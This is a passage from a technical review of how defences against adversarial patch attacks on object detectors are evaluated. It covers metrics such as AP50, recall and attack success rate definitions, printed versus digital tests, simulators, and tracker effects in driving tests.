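| Zhang and Wang's training | Tested | Missing |
| PBCAT training | Missing | Tested |

Testing the missing combinations of backbone and training method would separate the effects of the two. All four models should get the same number of training steps and equally careful tuning. Even the fairer comparison used unequal training, since PBCAT's training on Faster R-CNN took ten hours longer than AdvOD's. Training AdvOD for the same time would show whether the extra computation matters.

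Rebuilding a baseline can also weaken it. LGS, APE, PatchZero and AD-YOLO had no released code, so Li and colleagues reproduced them from the papers that described them and replaced AD-YOLO's original YOLO model with Faster R-CNN. This allows a comparison of every defence on one detector, but a low score could reflect a mistake in the reproduction or a poor fit with the new detector. Before using a rebuilt baseline, a researcher should check that it reaches roughly the published score in its original setting.

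The comparison between AdROD and adversarial training is unequal in a different way, because Wu and colleagues trained AdROD on all the COCO classes but gave each adversarially trained baseline patches on only one kind of object. They correctly concluded that AdROD generalises better than the baselines they tested, but adversarial training can cover more kinds of object. PBCAT, for example, puts patches on objects of all 80 COCO classes during training. A baseline trained that way might have done much better on people and cars, and a carmaker would be more likely to use it.

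## Which numbers should be reported?

Most papers report robustness as AP50 under attack or as an attack success rate. AP50 can stay high while a detector becomes useless in practice, and researchers define attack success in many ways.

### What AP50 under attack hides

Suppose a detector finds ten people, each with a confidence of 0.9. An attack lowers all ten scores to 0.2 but leaves the boxes in place. If there are no false detections, AP50 is 100% before and after the attack, because it uses the scores only to rank the boxes. But a system that acts only on boxes above 0.5 misses all ten people after the attack.

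If the detector also returns five false boxes at 0.3, they rank below the ten people before the attack and cost nothing. After the attack they rank above them. Precision is then 1/6 at the first person found and rises to 10/15 at the last. The usual interpolation applies that highest value to the whole curve:

$$\text{AP50}=\frac{10}{10+5}=66.7\%$$

AP50 now shows some damage, but only because of the false boxes. Recall above 0.5 is zero in both cases. If the evaluation software discards boxes below 0.3 before computing AP50, the score is also zero in both cases, so a paper should state any such cut-off.

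Recall at the operating threshold, the confidence above which the system acts, should be reported alongside AP50. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, point out that AP doesn't indicate which threshold to use. They also describe two detectors that both have an AP of 50%. One finds half of the objects with no false boxes, and the other finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box for each. A patch that hides half the people could therefore leave a detector with the same AP as a patch that only causes duplicates.

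They propose a different measure, the LRP error, which is calculated at a single confidence threshold:

$$\text{LRP}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N_{TP}}\frac{1-\text{IoU}_i}{1-\tau}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}}{N_{TP}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}}$$

Each missed object ($N_{FN}$) or false box ($N_{FP}$) counts as a full error. Each correct box ($N_{TP}$) counts as a partial error that grows as its fit gets worse. The lowest IoU allowed for a correct box is $\tau$, usually 0.5. If the ten boxes in the example each have an IoU of 0.8, the error at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.4 before the attack and 1 after it.

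But Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest error over all thresholds. An evaluator who repeats this search after the attack will choose a threshold below 0.2 and get an error of 0.4 again. The evaluator should instead choose the threshold on clean images and keep it for the attacked ones.

The same confidence score can mean different things in different detectors, so Xiang and colleagues match detectors by their recall on clean images. For example, an evaluator could set each detector's threshold so that it finds 80% of objects when there is no attack. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) instead sets the threshold to keep precision above 99%, which is closer to what an operator who can tolerate few false alarms would choose. It also describes how AP can fall even if the attack hides no real faces, because the detector may falsely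 report a face on the patch itself.

Average confidence is another option. *ARMOR* (2026), which describes adversarial training for detecting cars in aerial images, reports the mean and standard deviation of confidence over all real objects, alongside AP. In the example above, the mean would fall from 0.9 to 0.2. But a mean of 0.5 could come from ten people at 0.5 each, or from five at 0.9 and five at 0.1. The standard deviation distinguishes these cases, though recall at the threshold measures more directly how many people the system misses.

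The choice between AP and recall can also change which defence looks best. In tests by Ma and colleagues, DISPATCH had a higher mAP than PAD under hiding attacks (89.3% against 87.2%) but a lower average recall (66.7% against 68.1%). They averaged recall over several IoU thresholds, so it also depends on how accurately the boxes are placed.

### One set of detections, many success rates

An attack success rate seems easier to interpret, but Winter and colleagues found that its definition changes with the kind of attack, which makes papers hard to compare. They give three examples:

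- EBAD's developers count the images in which the chosen object gets the attacker's label, in a box with an IoU above 0.3.
- For ASC, an attack that makes objects vanish, a detection is correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a threshold that depends on the detector.
- For ShiftAttack, which moves boxes, success requires that no correct box remains and that a misplaced box with the right label does.

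For AdROD, Wu and colleagues count frames with a missed, mislabelled or badly placed object, using a confidence threshold of 0.3.

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) defines success very differently for its appearing attacks. A patch succeeds if it produces at least one box with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. The paper discards boxes more than twice as large as the patch, since these may show a real object behind the patch, such as a bench. Patches made for Faster R-CNN caused it to report a false object in 43% of photographs, but an object of the intended class in only 17%.

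Ma and colleagues use APRICOT's definition for appearing attacks, but for hiding attacks they hold the detector to a much stricter standard. In their filmed tests, a hiding attack succeeds unless the detector produces a box with a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with the person. They chose 0.9 because everyone in the videos was clearly visible. But a person detected at 0.85 counts as hidden, so the success rate should be reported with the same rate for people without patches as a control.

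A made-up example shows how much these rules matter. Six people appear in separate images, and each wears a patch covering a tenth of their bounding box. The attacker wants the detector to label them as dogs.

| Person | Found before the attack? | Label after the attack | Confidence | IoU with the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No box | | |
| B | Yes | Person | 0.85 | 0.80 |
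| C | Yes | Person | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| D | Yes | Person | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| E | Yes | Dog | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| F | No | No box | | |

The next table shows the results of applying each rule to these detections, assuming a confidence threshold of 0.5 for ASC and a minimum IoU of 0.5 for rules that require a well-placed box but don't specify a minimum IoU.

| Rule | Successful attacks | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
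| DISPATCH (hiding) | A, B, C, D, E, F | 100% |
| ASC | A, C, D, E, F | 83% |
| AdROD | A, D, E, F | 67% |
| EBAD | E | 17% |
| ShiftAttack | D | 17% |
| APRICOT | None | 0% |

APRICOT's rule gives zero because every box is more than twice as large as the patch. Zero is reasonable for a rule designed to count false objects, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think that one attack was useless and another unbeatable.

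The definition of a successful attack can also include patch size. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), an attack succeeds only if it fools the detector and the total area of its patches is below a set limit. An attack that fools the detector can therefore count as a success in one test and a failure in another.

Reports on hiding attacks would be more useful if they listed missed, mislabelled and badly placed objects separately. A car might brake for a person labelled as a dog, but a camera that counts people would leave that person out of its count.

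### Objects the detector missed before the attack

The detector missed Person F even without an attack, so counting F as a success attributes an ordinary error to the attack. The undefended detector tested by Wu and colleagues had a recall of 51.5% on clean COCO images, so an evaluator who counted every missed object could report a success rate of about 48% without attacking anything.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) avoids this by counting only objects that the detector found before the attack. Its rate for vanishing attacks is the share of these objects that no detected box covers afterwards. In the example above, if any overlap counts as covering, only A is uncovered among the five people, so the rate is 20%.

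Leaving out objects the detector missed before the attack can make a poor detector look robust, though. Suppose one detector finds 90 of 100 people and loses 30 of them under attack, while another finds 60 and loses 15. The attack success rates are 33% and 25%, so the second detector looks more robust. But it finds only 45 people under attack, compared with 60 for the first. Reporting the number found before and after the attack, out of the same 100 people, avoids both problems.

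### Separating missed objects from wrong labels

mAP falls when a detector misses an object and when it gives the object the wrong label. Winter and colleagues use two additional measures to tell these errors apart. The first is AP with all classes merged into one, so a dog box on a person counts as correct if it fits well enough. The second is the classification success ratio, or CSR:

$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\text{objects found and given the right class}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

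For each real object, the evaluator takes the box with the highest confidence among those that fit the object and checks its class. The table gives both measures as percentages for an undefended YOLOv3.

| Attack | Merged-class AP | CSR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD (30 levels) | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| OSFD | 5.2 | 25.6 |

EBAD, a mislabelling attack, cut CSR by about half but merged-class AP by only a fifth. OSFD cut merged-class AP by 93% and CSR by 70%. AP may have fallen more than CSR under OSFD partly because of the attack's false boxes, which lower AP but don't directly affect CSR.

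Missed objects lower CSR because it divides by all real objects, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localisation failures. If a detector misses half the objects and labels the rest correctly, its CSR is 50%. Dividing by the number of objects it found would be a better measure of labelling alone, and would give 100% in this case. An evaluator could report that figure beside the share of objects found.

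Comparing CSR with merged-class AP can show what adversarial training has improved. Under the strongest EBAD attack, training YOLOv3 on OSFD images raised CSR by 21 points but merged-class AP by less than three, so on these test images the training mostly improved the predicted class labels.

### Finding the patch and finding the person

Developers of defences that remove patches may report how accurately the defences locate patches. Zheng and colleagues compared this accuracy with how well the defences stopped patches from hiding people from the detector. NAPGuard was best at locating patches, but NutNet was best at keeping people detectable, even though it was only average at locating patches.

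The table gives results, in per cent, for five attacks in the APDE benchmark. "Overlap" is the IoU between the predicted and real patch areas, pooled over all images.

| Attack | NAPGuard overlap | NAPGuard AP50 | NutNet overlap | NutNet AP50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-SEA | 77.2 | 79.2 | 18.1 | 68.0 |
| AdvPatch | 65.2 | 74.4 | 20.8 | 72.3 |
| AdvTexture (as a patch) | 49.2 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 80.2 |
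| DM-NAP | 35.0 | 74.0 | 13.0 | 81.3 |
| GNAP | 10.6 | 81.3 | 38.9 | 80.5 |

Against DM-NAP, NAPGuard had almost three times NutNet's overlap but raised AP50 by only 3 points, compared with 10 for NutNet. Removing part of a patch may be enough to stop it working. A mask that also covers some background has a lower overlap, even if the person remains easy to detect.

Locating the patch still helps in some cases. NAPGuard did better than NutNet on both measures against T-SEA and AdvPatch, and NutNet's lead in mean AP50 across the whole benchmark was less than one point. But patch location is a poor substitute for measuring whether the detector finds the person. It also can't be used to compare these defences with adversarial training, which doesn't produce a patch mask.

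### Clean accuracy and false alarms

Any report of a detector's robustness should also give its clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues report four measures of clean accuracy on COCO, shown here in per cent. The last column averages mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | mAP at 0.50 | mAP at 0.50–0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.6 | 51.5 | 56.2 | 37.1 |
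| SAC | 66.7 | 51.3 | 55.8 | 36.9 |
| ObjectSeeker | 66.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 36.9 |
| AdROD | 64.6 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 35.8 |
| Adversarial training on people | 64.2 | 49.9 | 53.9 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 63.4 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 34.6 |
| JPEG compression | 65.6 | 49.2 | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| LGS | 61.3 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 30.1 |

Adversarial training lowered precision by 2 to 3 points and recall by 1 to 2. Wu and colleagues say that AdROD has better clean accuracy than the adversarially trained detectors. Its mAP is only 0.2 points higher at an IoU of 0.50 but more than a point higher in the stricter average, which suggests that its advantage is mainly in placing boxes accurately.

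Papers should report clean accuracy for every detector, across all the classes it is meant to find. Li and colleagues give clean AP50 for PBCAT only on Faster R-CNN and only for people. Their PBCAT-trained FCOS scored 58.0% under AdvPatch, but without a clean score, readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the attack.

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much extra false boxes reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues kept every box from all ten of AdROD's detectors, clean mAP was 42.4%. The final version, which uses filtering and merging, raised clean mAP to 54.1%, but the success rate under SysAdv was 19.5% in both cases.

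AP doesn't fully measure false alarms either, since false boxes don't lower it if they rank below every correct detection. Evaluators should also report the number of false boxes per image at the operating threshold, with and without an attack. Even one false alarm per thousand frames means one every 50 seconds at 20 frames per second.

Defences that raise alerts need a similar figure. *DetectorGuard* (2021) describes a system that raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that the detector's boxes don't cover. Raising the detector's confidence threshold removes boxes and leaves more objects without one, which causes more false alerts. The paper therefore reports the false alert rate at stated levels of clean recall.

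### Variation between attacks and between runs

An average over attacks can hide a weakness, so a paper should also give the result for each attack. In tests by Winter and colleagues, YOLOv3's mAP over eight attack settings averaged 67.0% after training on OSFD images and 64.1% after training on the strongest EBAD images. A developer who expects mislabelling attacks might still choose the EBAD-trained model, which scored 12 points higher under the strongest EBAD attack.

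Training the same detector twice with different random seeds often gives different scores. If a paper reports only one run per method, readers can't tell whether a small lead would appear again in a second run. For example, Li and colleagues report that PBCAT leads AdvOD by about one point under the per-image patch attack on FCOS and DN-DETR, but they don't report the spread across runs. They also give two figures for PBCAT under AdvTexture that differ by three points, perhaps because of a typing error or a second run.

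The test images add uncertainty of their own. Under SysAdv, the attack success rate was 19.5% with AdROD and 19.0% with adversarial training on stop signs. Wu and colleagues used 256 stop signs from COCO, so the 95% margin of error for the second figure is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times 0.81}{256}}\approx 0.048$$

or nearly 5 points either way. The two defences are therefore indistinguishable on this test. Frames from the same video resemble one another, so a test on video has a larger margin than this formula gives.

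Bayer and colleagues fix the random seed that places the patches, so their test images differ only in the patch's content. This reduces one source of noise and makes comparisons between patches fairer, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with a newly trained detector. Ma and colleagues average their DISPATCH results over three runs because its diffusion model is random. They would also need to report the spread to show how much the runs differed.

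An evaluator should ideally adversarially train several detectors with different seeds, run a new attack on each, and report the mean and the range. Three PBCAT runs on Faster R-CNN would take five and a half days on the hardware that Li and colleagues used. If that takes too long, repeating only the closest comparisons would still help.

### Cost in training and at run time

Li and colleagues report these training times on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards:

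| Detector | AdvOD | PBCAT | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 34 hours | 44 hours | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 hours | 38 hours | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 hours | 48 hours | 50% |

They call the increase slight, which understates it for DN-DETR. They attribute it mainly to choosing the patch locations on the CPU, and expect that moving this step to the GPUs would reduce it. The hours also exclude the adversarial training of the backbone, which they downloaded already trained. A developer using a YOLO model might have to do that training too.

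Adversarial training doesn't slow the detector down once it is in use, which is a major advantage over most other defences. The continuous mode of AdROD, a defence that uses extra detectors, takes 13 times as long as the ordinary detector and runs at 5.4 frames per second on a small computer for vehicles and robots. Wu and colleagues also built a mode that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It runs at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and 13.9 under attack. Both speeds are worth reporting because the detector is slowest when the car may need to react.

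Run times can be hard to compare between papers. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAC was the fastest defence at 44 milliseconds per image, while LGS took 832. Wu and colleagues found LGS faster than SAC, with LGS taking 1.1 times as long as the undefended detector and SAC 5.6 times. Differences in code and hardware probably explain the conflict, so a paper should state both and include the undefended detector's time on the same machine.

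## Can a digital test stand in for a printed one?

Most robustness scores in this field come from patterns that software pasted onto images, because printing and photographing the patterns takes far more work. Li and colleagues argue that these digital tests are enough to judge a defence such as PBCAT. They say attacks usually succeed less often in the physical world, because printing is imperfect and conditions such as lighting vary. A defence that works against a digital pattern should then work at least as well against the printed version.

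This conclusion needs two further premises. The detector has to work as well on the new scenes as on the test images when nobody is attacking it, and the printed pattern must be no better suited to the defence than the digital one. Let $C$ be the detector's score without an attack and $D$ the number of points that the attack removes. The printed test gives at least as high a score as the digital one only if

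$$C_{\text{print}}-D_{\text{print}}\;\ge\;C_{\text{digital}}-D_{\text{digital}}$$

Li and colleagues' argument concerns only $D$. Their PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN scored 95.4% on clean photographs and 77.6% under AdvPatch, a drop of 17.8 points. If printing halved that drop, the detector would still score below 77.6% outdoors if its clean score there were more than 8.9 points lower.

### Does printing weaken the attack?

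Attacks usually work less well when printed, though some of the measured loss has other causes. For APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues pasted 60 patches into COCO images and gave printed copies to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 photographs of them in public places. The table shows the percentage of these appearing attacks that succeeded against the detector each patch was made for.

| Detector | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, printed | Intended class, pasted | Intended class, printed |
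| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 89 | 43 | 50 | 17 |
| SSD | 70 | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| RetinaNet | 78 | 29 | 39 | 3 |

But the pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the printed ones produced the intended class more often than the pasted ones (15% against 7%), though they produced fewer false objects overall (41% against 80%). SSD patches covering 10% to 20% of the image did about equally well in both forms, at 63% and 62%, but that group had only 22 photographs. So part of the apparent loss from printing is an effect of distance, which a digital test could reproduce by using smaller patches.

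Distance also matters for hiding attacks. Wu and colleagues attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it. The table shows how often the patch defeated an undefended YOLO detector.

| Distance to the sign | Frames in which the attack succeeded | Explanation given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 12 m | No effect | The camera can't capture the pattern well enough |
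| 12 to 8 m | 78% | |
| 8 to 4 m | 100% | |
| 4 to 1 m | 46% | The patch's optimisation included few close-ups |

If the frames were evenly spaced along the road, the printed attack's average success rate would be about 45% for the whole approach but 77% for a video that started at 12 metres. The same attack succeeded 72.8% of the time when pasted digitally onto COCO stop signs. Printing would therefore seem to weaken the attack if the video covered the whole approach, but not if it started at 12 metres.

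Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and at five light levels. The patches did less harm as the distance increased, with AP50 for people rising from 60% to 85%. They also did less harm in brighter light. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where their scores were 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Photographing mostly from far away or from the side will therefore make a defence look better than it is.

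### Errors that come from the defence

In the same photographs, the second premise clearly fails for PAD, a defence that finds patches and blacks them out. PAD had nearly the highest average score in Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, but many other defences overtook it on the printed patches. It still found the patches, but it also mistook people for patches and blacked them out. The detector then missed those people, and a weaker attack doesn't reduce that kind of error.

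Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defences that do well in digital tests generally do well against printed patches too. That is probably right for most of the defences they tested, but the test was small, with 540 frames, or an average of 18 per patch. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations even at a single angle, so they can't have photographed every patch under every combination.

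An adversarially trained detector has no separate step that can black out a person. It could still lose accuracy in unfamiliar scenes, or report people who aren't there because it has learned to associate patches with people. Photographs of the same scenes without the patch would reveal the loss of accuracy, and photographs of the patch without a person would reveal the false detections.

Printed tests of AdROD, the defence that generates new detectors for each frame, show how much results can vary. Its developers, Wu and colleagues, tested it on their own road and in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. For the challenge, they made two versions of the SysAdv patch at different resolutions. A car with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller, drove past at 20 km/h. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

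| Test | Undefended | AdROD, continuous | AdROD, on demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted onto COCO images | 72.8 | 19.5 | Not tested |
| Own road | 0 to 100, by distance | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Challenge, high-resolution patch | 75.9 | 31.0 | 34.5 |
| Challenge, low-resolution patch | 71.9 | 21.9 | 34.4 |

In the challenge, the printed patches fooled the undefended detector about as often as the pasted ones had, and fooled AdROD slightly more often. The AdROD result is the opposite of what Li and colleagues' argument predicts, but the difference may be chance. The six challenge rates match whole numbers of frames out of 29 and 32, so each patch was probably tested on only one short pass. With 29 frames, the 95% margin of error on 31.0% is about 17 points either way, before allowing for the similarity of neighbouring frames.

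The difference between 2.5% and 31.0% is harder to attribute to chance. A developer who had tested only on the first road would have expected the defence to fail in about one frame in 40, rather than nearly one in three.

### Printed patterns made for other detectors

The third premise concerns which pattern gets printed. Li and colleagues optimised their digital attacks directly against the PBCAT-trained detector. But their physical test consisted of four videos, indoors and outdoors, supplied by the researchers who invented AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The people in them wore clothes made for those earlier attacks, so the patterns weren't optimised against PBCAT.

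An ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the people in these clothes, while the PBCAT-trained one found them "in most frames". Li and colleagues don't give a score, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. Even a high score would be hard to interpret, because the pattern was both printed and made for a different model, and either could have weakened the attack. The change of model can have a large effect by itself. In the digital tests, transferred patches lost almost all their ability to fool PBCAT-trained detectors, whereas an AdvPatch pattern optimised directly on the PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN lowered its AP50 to 77.6%.

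The other printed tests of defences have the same weakness, because their patches were not designed to beat the defence being tested. Zheng and colleagues photographed patches made on undefended detectors and ran their adaptive attacks only on digital images. Wu and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacks only digitally, and their road test used a printed patch from the standard SysAdv attack. APRICOT's patches date from 2019, so they could not have been designed to beat newer defences.

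None of these studies printed a pattern optimised against the defended detector. Their digital tests included a well-informed attacker, but only their printed tests included the effects of printing and weather. Low attack success rates in both kinds of test don't guarantee a low rate for a printed adaptive pattern, although printing would probably weaken that pattern too. This would be easy to check for a flat patch, because the tester has already optimised the pattern for the digital test and only needs to print it, provided that the optimisation allowed for printable colours and changes of view.

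### Options between pasting and printing

Testers can choose between several methods that are more realistic than simple pasting but easier to repeat than a road test.

| Method | What the tester can control | What the test loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of printed patches, such as APRICOT | Which detector and defence to run on identical real photographs | New patterns, sizes and positions |
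| Simulator, such as PADetBench | Weather, sun, distance, angle and pattern, one at a time | Real cameras, printers and scenery |
| Realistic pasting, such as REAP | The pattern, including one optimised against the defence | Printing errors, uneven light and movement |

APRICOT's strength is its natural variety. The volunteers chose the places, distances and angles, and about a quarter of the photographs show a patch that isn't lying flat. But because these conditions vary together, it's hard to tell which one caused a failure. Severe angles are also rare, appearing in only 1.5% of the photographs.

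*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used CARLA, a driving simulator, to compare 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors. The simulator can render a car or person with one pattern, then with another, while keeping every shadow and camera position the same, which no one could do on a real street. The benchmark also renders each scene with no pattern and with random noise, to separate the effect of an attack from that of an odd-looking surface.

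The simulator is best for questions about a single condition, such as whether a detector fails at dusk. It is less useful for estimating absolute risk, since rendered people may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. The benchmark also imports finished patterns from earlier attacks. To test an adversarially trained detector properly, an evaluator would have to make new patterns against it and import those.

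Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took a middle route. They started with real street photographs containing 14,651 traffic signs and worked out how a patch would look on each one:

1. Software traces the outline of the sign and finds four reference points on it, or three on a triangular sign.
2. The points determine how to tilt and stretch the patch so that it lies flat on the sign.
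3. The software measures how bright and how contrasted the sign is in the photograph, and adjusts the patch to match.

The third step changes each pixel value $P$ of the patch to

$$P'=\alpha P+\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. On a dim sign where those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5, a black patch pixel becomes 0.1 and a white one 0.5. The patch keeps only 40% of its contrast. This turned out to matter more than the tilt. Without the lighting step, the attack lowered mAP by a further 17 points on the detector YOLOF and 15 on Faster R-CNN.

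To check REAP, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, then compared the real patches with rendered ones. The typical pixel error was 0.11, or about 28 levels out of 255 if their scale runs from 0 to 1. So REAP gets the overall brightness about right but not the exact colours. It also applies one adjustment to the whole patch, so it can't reproduce a shadow that falls across half of it.

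Testers can compute gradients through all these steps, so they can optimise a patch against a defended detector under fairly realistic conditions. Hingun and colleagues did this for detectors they had adversarially trained on patches. They compared the results with a cruder test, in which they pasted a drawing of a patched sign onto a random background. The table gives attack success rates on Faster R-CNN in per cent.

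| Patch on the sign | Training | Crude pasting | REAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 by 10 inches | Ordinary | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| 10 by 10 inches | Adversarial | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | Ordinary | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | Adversarial | 98.8 | 53.6 |

These figures support Li and colleagues' claim that simple digital tests are harder on a defence, but they also show that such tests can be misleading. Against the large patches, adversarial training looks useless under crude pasting, yet under REAP it prevented about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. With the small patch, an ordinary DINO detector looked safer than an adversarially trained YOLOF under crude pasting (56.9% against 73.4%), but less safe under REAP (28.0% against 12.7%).

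Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that adversarial training may be enough to stop realistic patch attacks on signs, but two of their results suggest that the attacks could have been stronger. A small patch made on the adversarially trained YOLOF fooled the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN 7.0% of the time, while one made directly on that Faster R-CNN fooled it 5.1% of the time. This is a warning sign that the direct attack was weak.

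The other odd result is that the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. Testers could check this by putting patches on walls and lamp posts.

Making a separate patch for every sign raised the success rate to 16.0% on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and 2.7% on DINO. Hingun and colleagues call the 2.7% an upper bound for all the threat models they considered, though a stronger attack could exceed it. They say the result needs more research before anyone can be fully confident in it.

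### A missed frame is not a missed stop

All these tests count images or frames, but a car's camera captures the same sign many times as the car approaches. Most driving systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which keeps track of an object for a while after the detector loses it. Whether the car stops depends on when the misses happen and how many come in a row.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three earlier stop-sign attacks. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four undefended detectors found them at each distance. They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and brakes. The most effective attack succeeded in 71.2% of frames, yet none made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

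The attacks worked mainly at long range, where even an ordinary sign is hard to detect. At closer range, the detector found the sign often enough for the tracker to pick it up before the car had to brake. For example, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, and under one attack YOLOv3 found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

A tracker typically drops an object only after a set number of misses in a row. If the attack succeeds in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a given run of $R$ frames are all misses is $p^R$. At $R=6$, a setting used in the driving system Baidu Apollo, this chance is under 5% for $p=0.6$ and 53% for $p=0.9$. At $R=40$, it is 1.5% for $p=0.9$. A modest improvement in the detector's frame-level score can therefore have a large effect or no effect on the car's behavior.

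The simulator also dropped detections independently at random. In real video, neighbouring frames look alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Misses then last for more consecutive frames, and the simulation may have made the car look safer than it was. With only ten runs per setting, zero observed failures are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

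The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. In another test at 35 mph, one of the original attacks caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker settings. A car that brakes more gently has to start braking about 36 metres away instead of 20, and the patch worked much better at that range.

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv to target the distances that matter. A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches, the sign appears small in far more frames than it appears large. If a sign is 30 pixels wide at 30 metres, the car has to travel almost a metre for it to grow by one pixel. At 10 metres, when the sign is 90 pixels wide, 11 centimetres is enough. SysAdv therefore draws each size $s$ with a probability proportional to $1/s^2$. It also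 leaves out distances at which the car is already too close to stop.

Against YOLOv5, the new attack raised the success rate per frame from 41.0% to 62.3%, and violations at 35 mph went from none to all ten runs. Judged by the frame-level rates alone, it would have seemed only about 50% more effective.

The tracker gave pedestrians less protection. The simulated car hit a person wearing an existing adversarial T-shirt in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% after Wang and colleagues adapted the pattern to the critical distances. The zero for stop signs therefore shouldn't reassure anyone evaluating a person detector.

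Wu and colleagues ran similar simulations for AdROD, using a patch partly adjusted to the surrounding light. Their simulated car began to stop once the detector found the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch on the sign, the undefended car's performance worsened rapidly as its speed increased, partly because a faster car gets fewer frames. At 20 frames per second, the camera captures about 72 frames over the last 20 metres at 20 km/h, but only 36 at 40 km/h.

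In simulation, AdROD's continuous mode never missed a stop, while its on-demand mode rarely missed one, at 40 km/h. The on-demand mode starts its extra detectors only after three missed frames, and at high speed that delay uses up braking distance. The two modes had looked similar in road tests, with attack success rates of 2.5% and 5.8% per frame. Wu and colleagues did not simulate adversarially trained detectors, so it is unknown how the lower attack success rates per frame against those detectors would affect stopping.

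### Tests on commercial cars

The most realistic test puts a printed sign in front of a car that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. In later tests on more cars, such attacks were much less successful.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three hiding attacks on four recent car models. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they made the patches using two public detectors and relied on the patches transferring to the cars. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source detector, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked on all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an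 average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to a form of memory. They placed a sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a car gets $n$ independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$. Then

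$$P(\text{hide})=p^{\,n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{appear})=1-(1-p)^{n}$$

If a detector gets ten independent chances to detect a sign during an approach, a hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance keeps the sign hidden throughout only 35% of approaches. An appearing attack that succeeds 10% of the time at each chance produces a false sign at least once in 65% of approaches.

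However, memory can't fully explain the low success rate. None of the six attacks on stop-sign recognition fooled the one car without memory, and the only car that any attack did fool had it. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' unknown models is at least as likely a cause. The attacks might also have done better at normal speeds. For safety, the cars drove at only 5 mph, which gives the system 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, compared with under five seconds at 25 mph.

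The makers of these cars don't disclose whether they use adversarial training, so the tests can't show how well it works on the road. The tests do affect which errors an evaluator should worry about. In a car that remembers signs, a defence against hiding attacks has to restore only one detection in time, but a defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach. Most evaluations of adversarially trained detectors, including PBCAT's, focus on hiding attacks.

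## Who sets the standard for such evaluations?

In practice, researchers set most of the standard by breaking one another's defences, reviewing one another's papers and building benchmarks that others copy in later work. The US military paid for the most organised attempt at independent testing, which has since ended. Official standards and laws leave the choice of tests largely to developers.

### How habits become defaults

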